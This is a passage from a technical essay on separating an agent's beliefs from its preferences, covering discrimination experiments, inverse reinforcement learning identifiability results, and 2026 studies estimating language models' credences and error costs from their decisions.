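| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer $6, an even split, so that offer doesn't show whether a proposer is fair or merely afraid of rejection. Asking her how likely she thought a $3 offer was to be accepted would help.

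The usual alternative is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible because students who want to know what college is worth face the same problem as labour economists, who have better data and still disagree. He concludes that research on decisions under uncertainty "cannot prosper on choice data alone". Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people to estimate the probability of events such as losing their job, being a victim of crime or dying. For people whose beliefs are too vague for a single number, Manski suggests asking for a range.

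### A low opinion or a dislike

Research on discrimination shows that economists can go wrong by assuming that beliefs are accurate. Economists call discrimination *taste-based* if an employer dislikes hiring members of a group, and *statistical* if she treats them differently because she thinks they are less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add that she may be wrong about the averages.

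In their model, an employer sees an applicant's test score, which measures productivity imperfectly. She combines the score with the average she believes holds for the applicant's group, and hires if the resulting estimate reaches a bar. A higher bar for one group represents a distaste for hiring its members. With the figures that Bohren and colleagues use in their illustration, the lowest score that gets an applicant hired is

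bar + 0.25 × (bar − believed group average).

For group M, the employer has a bar of 6 and believes that the average is 5, so applicants need 6.25. Suppose that applicants from group F need 6.75. Several employers would produce this result:

| Employer | Believed average for F | Bar for F | Score F needs on one test | Average F needs on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low opinion, no distaste | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 6.375 |
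| Accurate belief, some distaste | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 | 6.525 |
| Thinks the groups are equal, more distaste | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.75 | 6.575 |

Economists often try to find the cause by measuring how productive the groups really are. Suppose group F's true average is 4.5. A researcher who assumes the employer knows this will calculate a bar of 6.3 and report some distaste. If the employer actually believes the average is 3, the researcher has mistaken a false belief for distaste. If the employer believes the groups are equal, the researcher has underestimated the employer's distaste.

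Whether an employer's choices come from her beliefs or her tastes affects what she does next. Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who overestimates the gap between two groups but favours the weaker one in entry-level hiring. Her hiring may look just like that of an accurate and impartial employer. But if she doesn't also favour the weaker group in promotions, her low opinion of its members will hold them back there.

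A researcher can separate the explanations by giving employers more information about each applicant. With two similar tests, the employer relies less on her opinion of the group, so the 0.25 in the formula falls to 0.125, but her distaste does not shrink. The three employers now require different scores, and the researcher can find the bar by doubling the two-test score and subtracting the one-test score. The extra information has to be of the same kind, such as more customer reviews, because the employer may think a different kind, such as education, is more informative about one group than the other.

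This is consistent with the rule that no signal can distinguish an agent from its rescaled version, because the method assumes that the employer's gain from hiring rises linearly with productivity. Without that assumption, an employer could believe that both groups average 5 and set a bar of 6 for both, but have gains and losses from hiring a member of group F that become about 2.7 times as large with each point that the worker's productivity falls. She would mind a bad hire from group F far more than she would welcome a good one, and she would make the same decisions as the employer with the low opinion, however many tests she saw.

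### An experiment with employers

Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination that appeared in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination and 49 tested whether it came from tastes or beliefs. Only 11 discussed the possibility that the beliefs were wrong, and seven tested for it.

They then ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. 589 workers from the United States and India answered 50 mathematics questions. Then 577 employers each saw 20 workers' profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave age, gender, nationality and details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each correct answer, minus the wage. The wage was a random number below her offer, so she had no reason to misstate what she thought the worker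 was worth. Afterwards, employers estimated each group's average score.

The table gives wages in cents and scores in correct answers. A researcher who assumed that beliefs were accurate would infer taste by subtracting the actual score gap from the wage gap. The last column subtracts the believed score gap instead.

| Comparison | Wage gap | Actual score gap | Believed score gap | Taste, assuming accurate beliefs | Taste, using stated beliefs |
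|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 | −2.79 | 0.58 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Under 33 minus over 33 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although Americans scored slightly higher (a difference that could be due to chance). Employers expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake more than explains the gap in wages. Anyone who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would wrongly infer a prejudice against Americans. Employers also mistakenly expected younger workers to score nearly two points higher than older ones, but they offered both groups similar wages, so the wages alone would not reveal the mistake.

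The employers might have made up their beliefs to justify their offers. To check, Bohren and colleagues paid half of them for accurate estimates, and those employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest. The figures in the last column are less convincing as measures of taste. In all three comparisons, they imply a taste against the group that employers thought was better. The same figures could arise without any such taste if employers cautiously let their beliefs affect their offers only partly. Bohren and colleagues also suggest that some people prefer to pay groups equally out of fairness.

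Finally, the experimenters told employers the true average for each group and asked for offers on ten more workers. This information should change offers based on mistaken beliefs, but not offers based on dislike of a group. The advantage for Indians fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had scored. Both changes suggest that mistaken beliefs caused much of the original pattern. Unchanged offers would have been harder to interpret, because disliking a group sometimes leads people to hold on to a low opinion of it. The remaining advantage for Indians is also hard to interpret, since the experimenters didn't ask employers for their beliefs again. Employers may have favoured Indians for other reasons, or only partly believed the figures.

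## Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a *reward function*, which scores how good each situation is, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that explains it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for doing this. One is to have a machine learn a task by watching an expert. The other, which an auditor shares, is to know the reward for its own sake, for example to model an opponent at poker.

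IRL researchers usually describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the probability of each next state depends only on s and a. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1. In the ideal case, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and only the reward is unknown.

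For example, suppose a row of seven squares has V's good in square 1 and U's good in square 7. The agent moves one square left or right at each step and stops when it reaches either good. With γ = 0.5, each extra step halves what a good is worth. Suppose the agent goes left from each of squares 2 to 5 and right from square 6. From square 5, V's good is two steps farther away than U's, so the agent must value V's good more than four times as much as U's. From square 6, V's good is four steps farther away, so the agent must value it less than 16 times as much.

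### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

That conclusion assumes that the squares in between carry no reward. Without such assumptions, many more reward functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. To choose among them, they needed an extra rule favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

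*Potential shaping*, which Ng and other colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the row of squares, if Φ is 2 for square 4 and zero elsewhere, the agent gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 for entering square 4 and loses 2 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for only 1 when the agent decides whether to enter, which cancels the gain. The agent behaves as before, although its new reward function makes it look as if the agent likes entering square 4 and hates leaving.

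Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that varies its choices, taking better actions more often. An observer who knows its choice frequencies exactly still can't determine its rewards, because for any long-run values assigned to the states, some set of rewards fits the behaviour. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to find, one per action in each state. The choice frequencies provide only ten independent numbers, because the two in each state add up to 1, so ten numbers remain free. The agent's behaviour depends on the immediate reward plus the long-run value of the state an action leads to, and the observer can't tell how much comes from each. Dynamic choice models in economics have the same problem.

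A second set of observations can solve it. Suppose γ rises to 0.9 in the row of squares and the agent's rewards stay the same. An agent with the shaped reward would now gain 1 by entering square 4 but lose 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, discounted to the time of entry, by leaving it. It would therefore become reluctant to pass through square 4, and the observer can check for this. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. The constant never affects a choice in their setting, where the agent goes on acting for ever. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are too similar for this method. They are too similar if shaping a reward one way in the first and another way in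 the second can produce identical results.

How much remains open also depends on what kind of behaviour the observer sees. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work this out for a long list of cases, including these three:

| What the observer sees | Rewards that still fit |
|---|---|
| All of the agent's best actions in each state | Any reward that makes exactly the same actions best |
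| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Rewards that differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between outcomes of the same action |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another | Only the true reward, except that rewards for impossible events can be anything |

The results assume unlimited data and an observer who knows exactly how the noise works. The judge's mistakes help show how far apart two options are in value, because mistakes are more common when the values are close. If the judge never made mistakes, its choices would reveal only how the options rank.

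The ambiguity most like the one between agents A and B comes from moving reward between outcomes. Suppose an action leads to one outcome 10% of the time and to another 90% of the time. A reward of 81 for the rare outcome gives the action an average reward of 8.1, and so does a reward of 9 for the common one. But if the environment changes so that the outcomes are equally likely, these averages become 40.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on an action's outcome, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any values at all wherever the probabilities have changed. The observer in this example knows the probabilities and can change them, but the ones that matter for A and B are their own credences, which stay the same when someone redesigns the environment.

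### An agent that is unsure of its reward

Suppose an agent has credence cᵢ in each value i and gives it weight wᵢ. Let rᵢ(s) measure how well state s serves that value, so that the agent's reward in s is wᵢ · rᵢ(s) if value i is right. The agent can't learn anything more about which value is right. For any policy π, let d(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s, with later visits discounted. If value i is right, the policy is worth

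Σₛ d(s) · wᵢ · rᵢ(s).

The agent doesn't know which value is right, so it averages over them:

Σᵢ cᵢ · Σₛ d(s) · wᵢ · rᵢ(s) = Σₛ d(s) · [Σᵢ cᵢ · wᵢ · rᵢ(s)].

The expression in square brackets is itself a reward function, the average of the candidate rewards with each counted at its effective weight. The agent's best policy is therefore the best policy for this average. This step works because d(s) is the same whichever value is right. An agent that never learns the right value can't go to different places depending on it.

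Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine that is learning a task from an expert, and is unsure of the expert's reward, should act on the average of the rewards it thinks possible. The same mathematics applies to an agent that is unsure of its own reward.

In the row of squares, A's two candidate rewards are 9 in square 1 if V is right and 9 in square 7 if U is right. B's are 81 in square 1 if V is right and 1 in square 7 if U is right. For both agents, the average reward is 8.1 in square 1 and 0.9 in square 7.

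From square 5, V's good is worth 8.1/16 ≈ 0.51 to both agents and U's is worth 0.9/4 ≈ 0.23, so both go left. From square 6, V's is worth 0.25 and U's is worth 0.45, so both go right.

An observer can recover the averages exactly if the agents are slightly erratic. Suppose both follow the logit formula with noise of size 1, and the observer knows this and knows that only the two end squares carry reward. Both agents go left from square 5 about 57% of the time and right from square 6 about 55% of the time, which are log odds of 0.281 and 0.197. If V's good is worth x and U's good is worth y, then

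x/16 − y/4 = 0.281 and y/2 − x/32 = 0.197.

The solution is x = 8.1 and y = 0.9 for both agents. IRL has worked perfectly, but it recovers only the product of credence and weight. This is the same rescaling problem, applied to whole policies instead of single acts.

Watching the agents in more environments doesn't help. Their average rewards are the same in every square, so they will behave identically in a longer row, with a different discount factor or with walls in the way. Cao and colleagues show that two environments are enough to determine the average reward. But no number of environments will separate an agent's confidence in a goal from how much it cares about it. IRL also can't show that either agent has any doubts.

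### When the agent can learn about its reward

The derivation no longer holds if the agent can find out which value is right. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that tries to serve a human's reward function without knowing it at first. Finding the best joint behaviour amounts to solving a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see part of the state, in this case the reward. In the best solutions, the robot actively learns about the reward and the human actively teaches the robot.

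Suppose square 4 now has a sign that tells the agent which value is right. An observer who recorded only the agent's position would see it go left from square 4 on some runs and right on others. No reward that depended only on the square would explain this well. If the observer also recorded the sign, they would see two policies, one for each value. If A and B never made mistakes, both would always go to V's good after a sign for V and to U's good after a sign for U.

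If both agents still have noise of size 1, the noise now makes them behave differently. A goes the right way from square 4 about 70% of the time after either sign. B does so 99.9% of the time after a sign for V, because so much is at stake, but only 52% of the time after a sign for U. The observer could work out from these rates that V has a weight of 9 for A and 81 for B.

However, this uses noise as a neutral good, like the parameter for the human's mistakes in the off-switch game. An agent with B's credences and weights might instead have noise of size 9 after a sign for V and 1/9 after a sign for U. It would then go the right way 70% of the time after either sign, just like A. Such an agent isn't absurd, since its error rate would just not depend on the stakes.

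### Separating the planner from the reward

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. A *planner*, in their terms, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

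Without further assumptions this is hopeless, because for any policy and any reward there is some planner that turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that always work. Applied to the agent in the row of squares, they are:

- The agent has no preferences and follows a fixed rule: left from squares 2 to 5, right from square 6.
- The agent is greedy and looks only one step ahead, and it gets a reward of 1 for each move that the rule prescribes.
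- The agent tries to get as *little* reward as possible at each step, and it gets −1 for each move that the rule prescribes.

More observations can't rule these out, since each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the agent does next.

Scientists normally deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward that generate a policy contain all the information needed to write the policy down, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate explanations are barely longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. A realistic account of a human, with all her biases, is probably longer. Reversing both her preferences and the way she acts on them gives another account of almost the same length that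 fits the same behaviour.

The argument depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest program, but doing so would build the answer into the language. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

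In these terms, A's credences belong to its planner and its weights belong to its reward. An observer who assumes that the agent is rational and has no doubts will infer a reward of 8.1 for V's good, while one who allows every possible planner can't infer even that. To recover the 0.9 and the 9 separately, an observer must assume enough about the planner to rule out the degenerate explanations, but still allow that the agent may have doubts.

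Several studies have used such assumptions to infer part of the planner along with the reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues did this for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, which they had to choose in advance. Other researchers learned the planner itself, assuming it was close to noisily rational and training on examples of planning. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer what a person believes about how her actions affect the world.

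Behaviour can reveal beliefs of this kind if the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Suppose a player will win a prize worth 10 to her if she gets across a rickety bridge, and she is indifferent between trying and accepting a guaranteed 6. She must think she has a 60% chance of crossing. In a later game with the same bridge and an unknown prize, she is indifferent between trying and a guaranteed 12, so the new prize must be worth 20 to her. This assumes that her beliefs about the bridge haven't changed and that she acts sensibly on them. To use the same method on A or B, an auditor would need at least one situation in which they already knew how much V mattered to the agent if V was right, which is half of what they are trying to find out.

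### When the agent's world model is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider almost the opposite problem to IRL. Their observer can see how much utility the agent gets, but doesn't know its *world model* (its beliefs about causes and effects). They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to this model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They then calculate which decisions the observer can rule out in a new environment.

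In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half of them do well on treatment 0. Suppose hospitals want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

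The 40% contribute 20 percentage points to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the remaining 60% would respond at this blood pressure. The AI might believe that all of them would do well only on treatment 1, or only on treatment 0. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the training data but give different success rates for the new patients. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

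The range is narrower when the new conditions were common in training, or when the AI has learned in several environments. Sometimes past behaviour can't rule out any decision, for example when the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can never conclude from behaviour that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, if fairness means that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. This is because the AI could always have beliefs about such hypothetical cases that imply its decisions are fair.

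Calculating these bounds requires knowing the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the marker that doctors record. If the AI counts at least 90% of the patients with a good marker as healthy, the possible advantage of treatment 1 runs from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the marker, the range is −1 to 1, and the observer learns nothing from behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know whether V's weight is 9 or 81 can't use these bounds to find out. An auditor who did know the weight could calculate the credence from the effective weight, and would need the bounds only for the agent's other beliefs.

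### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir handled the ambiguity of IRL by keeping every reward that fits the agent's behaviour. Their method gives each possible reward function a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, assuming that the agent is more likely to take an action the more valuable it would be under that reward. The result is a *posterior distribution*, which shows how plausible each reward is given the behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models in three stages.

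First, they infer the distribution. They took small and medium-sized models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and trained a version of each to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The original and the retrained model then each continued the same prompts, with about 20 tokens (word fragments) per continuation. The method treats the retrained model's continuation o⁺ as preferred to the original's o⁻, with probability

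P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

Here φ(o) is a list of numbers representing the text, θ is a list of unknown reward weights, and α sets the scale. Each prompt is a separate one-step decision, so the long-run values that complicate ordinary IRL don't arise.

The second stage checks whether the distribution can be trusted. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five batches and updated the distribution on each in turn to see whether it narrowed. They measured its spread by the log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the range of plausible rewards shrinks.

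| | Llama-3.2-1B, one round | Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Separation of toxic from non-toxic texts (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 | −1285 |

They also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. The spread of the inferred reward for a text detected these cases with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, on the same scale from chance to perfect. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6. The spread was also larger for texts unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This high correlation is unsurprising, because in a linear model the spread automatically grows as a text's features move away from the average.

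In the third stage, they used the average inferred reward to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did when trained with the real classifier. This is the study's best evidence that the method had found something close to the reward used in training. The framework also worked on a second task, helpfulness, ranking about 73% of pairs correctly.

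The narrowing of the distribution is weaker evidence, because a posterior usually narrows as data accumulate, even if the true reward isn't linear and so isn't among the candidates. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data came in one batch or five. If the one-round and five-round runs used the same pairs, the large difference in spread must come from approximations in the calculation. One approximation treats the uncertainty about each reward weight as independent of the rest, which hides cases where raising one weight and lowering another would fit the data equally well.

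In *Learning from Failures*, some of the same researchers (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) try to reduce the ambiguity in another way. They look for pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and require a larger gap between the two scores. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But if the pairs were already in the data, much of the shrinkage is only a matter of scale. A reward that ranks such a pair correctly by too small a margin will pass if all its weights are multiplied by a large enough number, which doesn't change how it ranks any texts.

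The spread of the distribution in *The Alignment Auditor* measures the auditor's uncertainty about a single list of reward weights, θ, not the model's own uncertainty about what is valuable. The experiments couldn't have tested for the model's uncertainty, since the training used one classifier as the reward throughout. If A and B were language models and the method worked perfectly on them, the distribution for each would narrow around 8.1 for V's good and 0.9 for U's. An auditor with little data might get a wide distribution for a model that had no doubts, and one with plenty of data would get a narrow distribution for B, even though B thinks V is probably wrong.

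## Estimating beliefs and costs from language models' decisions

An auditor using inverse reinforcement learning can at best learn that V's good has an effective weight of 8.1. If the auditor also knew the model's credence in V, dividing by it would give the weight, which is 8.1/0.9 = 9 for A and 8.1/0.1 = 81 for B. This would even distinguish A from B′, which makes all the same choices as A but has a credence of 0.1. The obvious way to learn a model's credence is to ask the model.

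Language models are in some ways easier to question than people. A researcher can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. The researcher can also repeat both questions as often as needed. In 2026 several studies used such answers to estimate models' beliefs and preferences together. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that models base their decisions on the probabilities they report.

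### Fitting costs to diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medical diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. For each patient, a model reported the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If it said it couldn't decide, the researchers counted this as deferring.

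Let p be the reported probability, M the cost of missing the condition, F the cost of a false alarm and D the cost of deferring. These costs are the weights in this setting, because they measure how much is at stake if the patient is ill or healthy. The expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Patient has the condition | (1 − p) · F |
| Patient does not have it | p · M |
| Defer | D |

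For example, suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A model with these costs should call a patient healthy if the probability of illness is below 10%, call the patient ill if it is above 60%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues assume that a model chooses by the logit formula, and they estimate the costs that make its actual decisions most likely. As in other discrete choice models, only the ratios M/F (4 in this example) and D/F (0.4) are meaningful.

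They then calculate how often a model made the decision that its reported probabilities and a given set of costs imply. The table compares the costs the models stated with costs fitted to their decisions. For the last two columns, the researchers added a probability for the patient to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, given its own reported probability | Fitted costs, given the true probability |
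|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Fitted costs describe the decisions much better than self-reported costs do for three of the four models. But fitted costs have an advantage, because the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions. A high score also doesn't always indicate coherent beliefs. A model that deferred on every patient would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero, whatever it believed. Yamin and colleagues found that models almost always deferred in some settings, which may explain GPT-5 Minimal's 98.6% on the diabetes task.

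### Models' accounts of their own costs

The models usually overstated how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, compared with the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models struggle to describe the costs behind their decisions. However, they asked the models what the relative costs *should* be. A doctor might answer that question with an ideal she doesn't live up to, even if she knows how she usually decides.

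In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni also fitted a logistic regression to earlier choices, which gives each attribute a coefficient for how strongly it affects the model's choices. They could then calculate which attribute contributed most to the predicted choice for each new pair.

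The regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute it identified as most decisive matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Agreement was no better (61.3%) when the model was asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was. Some of the mismatches were near ties. Disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But when the two methods disagreed, the regression's attribute usually had more effect on the choice. In 314 such cases, removing it changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named.

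Even a perfect regression of this kind would recover only effective weights. Durability may get a small coefficient because the model cares little about how long a drug's benefits last, or because it doubts that durability, as the table rates it, has much effect on the five-year outcome the prompt told it to improve.

### Changing costs and changing beliefs

If a model's beliefs and costs are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tried this with two kinds of prompt. In one, they told the model how bad each kind of error was. In the other, they left out costs and gave the model the true probability for each patient, which they had calculated from patient records or clinician-designed networks.

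For each prompt, the researchers predicted how much the total cost of the model's decisions would fall if the prompt changed only the costs or only the beliefs. They compared these predictions with the actual reductions across models, diseases and cost functions. Then they repeated the comparison using costs fitted to the decisions the model made after the prompt.

| What the prompt supplied | Correlation if only the targeted part changes | Correlation with costs refitted after the prompt |
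|---|---|---|
| Costs of errors | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| True probabilities | −0.26 | 0.75 |

Cost prompts affected the models' decisions roughly as changes in cost would. The first correlation is well below 1 largely because the models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. The fitted ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal. When the researchers used the costs the models seemed to have adopted, with the same reported beliefs, the predictions fitted closely.

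Giving the models true probabilities appeared to change their costs as well as their beliefs. Where the researchers predicted a larger benefit from correcting a model's beliefs, the actual benefit was, if anything, slightly smaller. Their predictions worked only after they also refitted the costs. Judging by the refitted costs, the models acted as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of making a mistake.

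The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 are less impressive than they look, because the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose benefits they are meant to predict. The values of 0.56 and −0.26 come from fairer tests, since those predictions use nothing the model did after the prompt.

In the diagnosis tasks, the costs estimated beforehand did not predict what models did once they had better probabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to separate credence from weight. Suppose an auditor estimates that a model has a credence of 0.1 in V and gives V a weight of 81. If the model's credence later rises to 0.5, the auditor will expect V's effective weight to rise from 8.1 to 40.5. That prediction is right only if the weight stays at 81 when the credence changes.

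One explanation is that seeing an explicit probability changes how a model trades off errors. Another is that the original cost estimates were wrong because the model had not been using the probability it reported. Yamin and colleagues also gave each model its own reported probability, which should make no difference to a model that is already using it. But the fitted costs changed substantially, and GPT-5 High's consistency rose from 74.6% to 100%. The wording of the prompts could partly explain this. A model deferred by saying that it couldn't make a decision, and it may have thought this option depended on whether it had enough information. A probability in the prompt would then make it more willing to decide, even if its view of the costs hadn't changed.

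In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce this uncertainty by telling models which costs to use. They also give the models a table of past cases, from which the models can work out the probability of an outcome in a new case. Given both the probability and the costs, and time to reason, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action. When it had to work out the probability itself, its decisions did not always match the probability it reported in a separate conversation. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens mainly because the decision and the report don't reflect the same belief. This supports the second explanation of Yamin and colleagues' result, although the tasks were quite different.

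### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder avoid treating any single answer as the model's belief. The hidden number that they infer for each case, z, draws on the answers to all 16 of their requests. One request asks for a numerical probability, and two others ask for a rough judgement of likelihood. The remaining 13 ask for decisions. One of these is a plain yes-or-no choice, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 come in matched sets of three. For example, these requests should all lead to the same decision:

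- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Screen or don't screen, given that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

The statistical model is simple. For each request, the log odds that the model says yes are

α + β · log[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are fitted separately for each request and β must be positive, so that a higher z always makes yes more likely. The value of z at which yes and no are equally likely is the model's *decision threshold* for that request.

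For the most capable models, z explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers the researchers had held back. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference. The strongest models also carried their beliefs over to new situations. When Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of the formula to two of the three wordings, or two of the three subject areas, it accurately predicted decisions in the third.

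Less capable models showed *framing effects*, meaning that they responded differently to equivalent requests. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt worded it differently. Inferring their beliefs from bets alone would therefore have underestimated their confidence. Smolin and Wilder point out that the higher threshold isn't necessarily irrational, because the models might dislike risk. The effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

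The most useful result for an auditor is that, in the best models, the numerical report alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance the researchers got from all the other available answers. One question therefore works nearly as well as 15, at least for ranking cases from less to more likely.

But the reported probability also sets the scale on which Smolin and Wilder measure belief, because they assume that a model's reports are on average equal to z. The decisions don't require this assumption. If the true odds were only a third of what z implies, adding β · log 3 to every α would leave all the predicted decisions unchanged. A decision threshold of 20% on the scale of the reports would then really be 7.7%. The decisions can therefore confirm that a model's reports rank cases in the right order, but the probabilities assigned to those cases come from the reports themselves.

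A model's belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for the probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The reported probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. An auditor who asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another may therefore be measuring two somewhat different beliefs, even if the model is honest in both.

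### Distorted reports

Random variation of this kind is fairly harmless, since it tends to average out. A constant distortion is more serious. Suppose training has taught a model to overstate risks, so that it always reports odds of illness three times as high as it believes. If it calls patients healthy below a reported 10% and ill above a reported 60%, an observer who trusts the reports will infer that it considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. As with the doctor who misjudges the odds by a factor of k, the same decisions also fit quite different costs:

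| | Accurate reports | Reports that triple the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability below which it says healthy | 10% | 10% |
| What it believes at that point | 10% | 3.6% |
| Reported probability above which it says ill | 60% | 60% |
| What it believes at that point | 60% | 33% |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | 4 | 12 |
| Cost of deferring if the patient is healthy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cost of deferring if the patient is ill | 0.4 | 1.2 |

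The costs in the last column are plausible, because a delay does more harm to someone who is ill. Yamin and colleagues rule them out by assuming that deferring costs the same whether or not the person is ill. Deferral therefore serves as the neutral good in their method.

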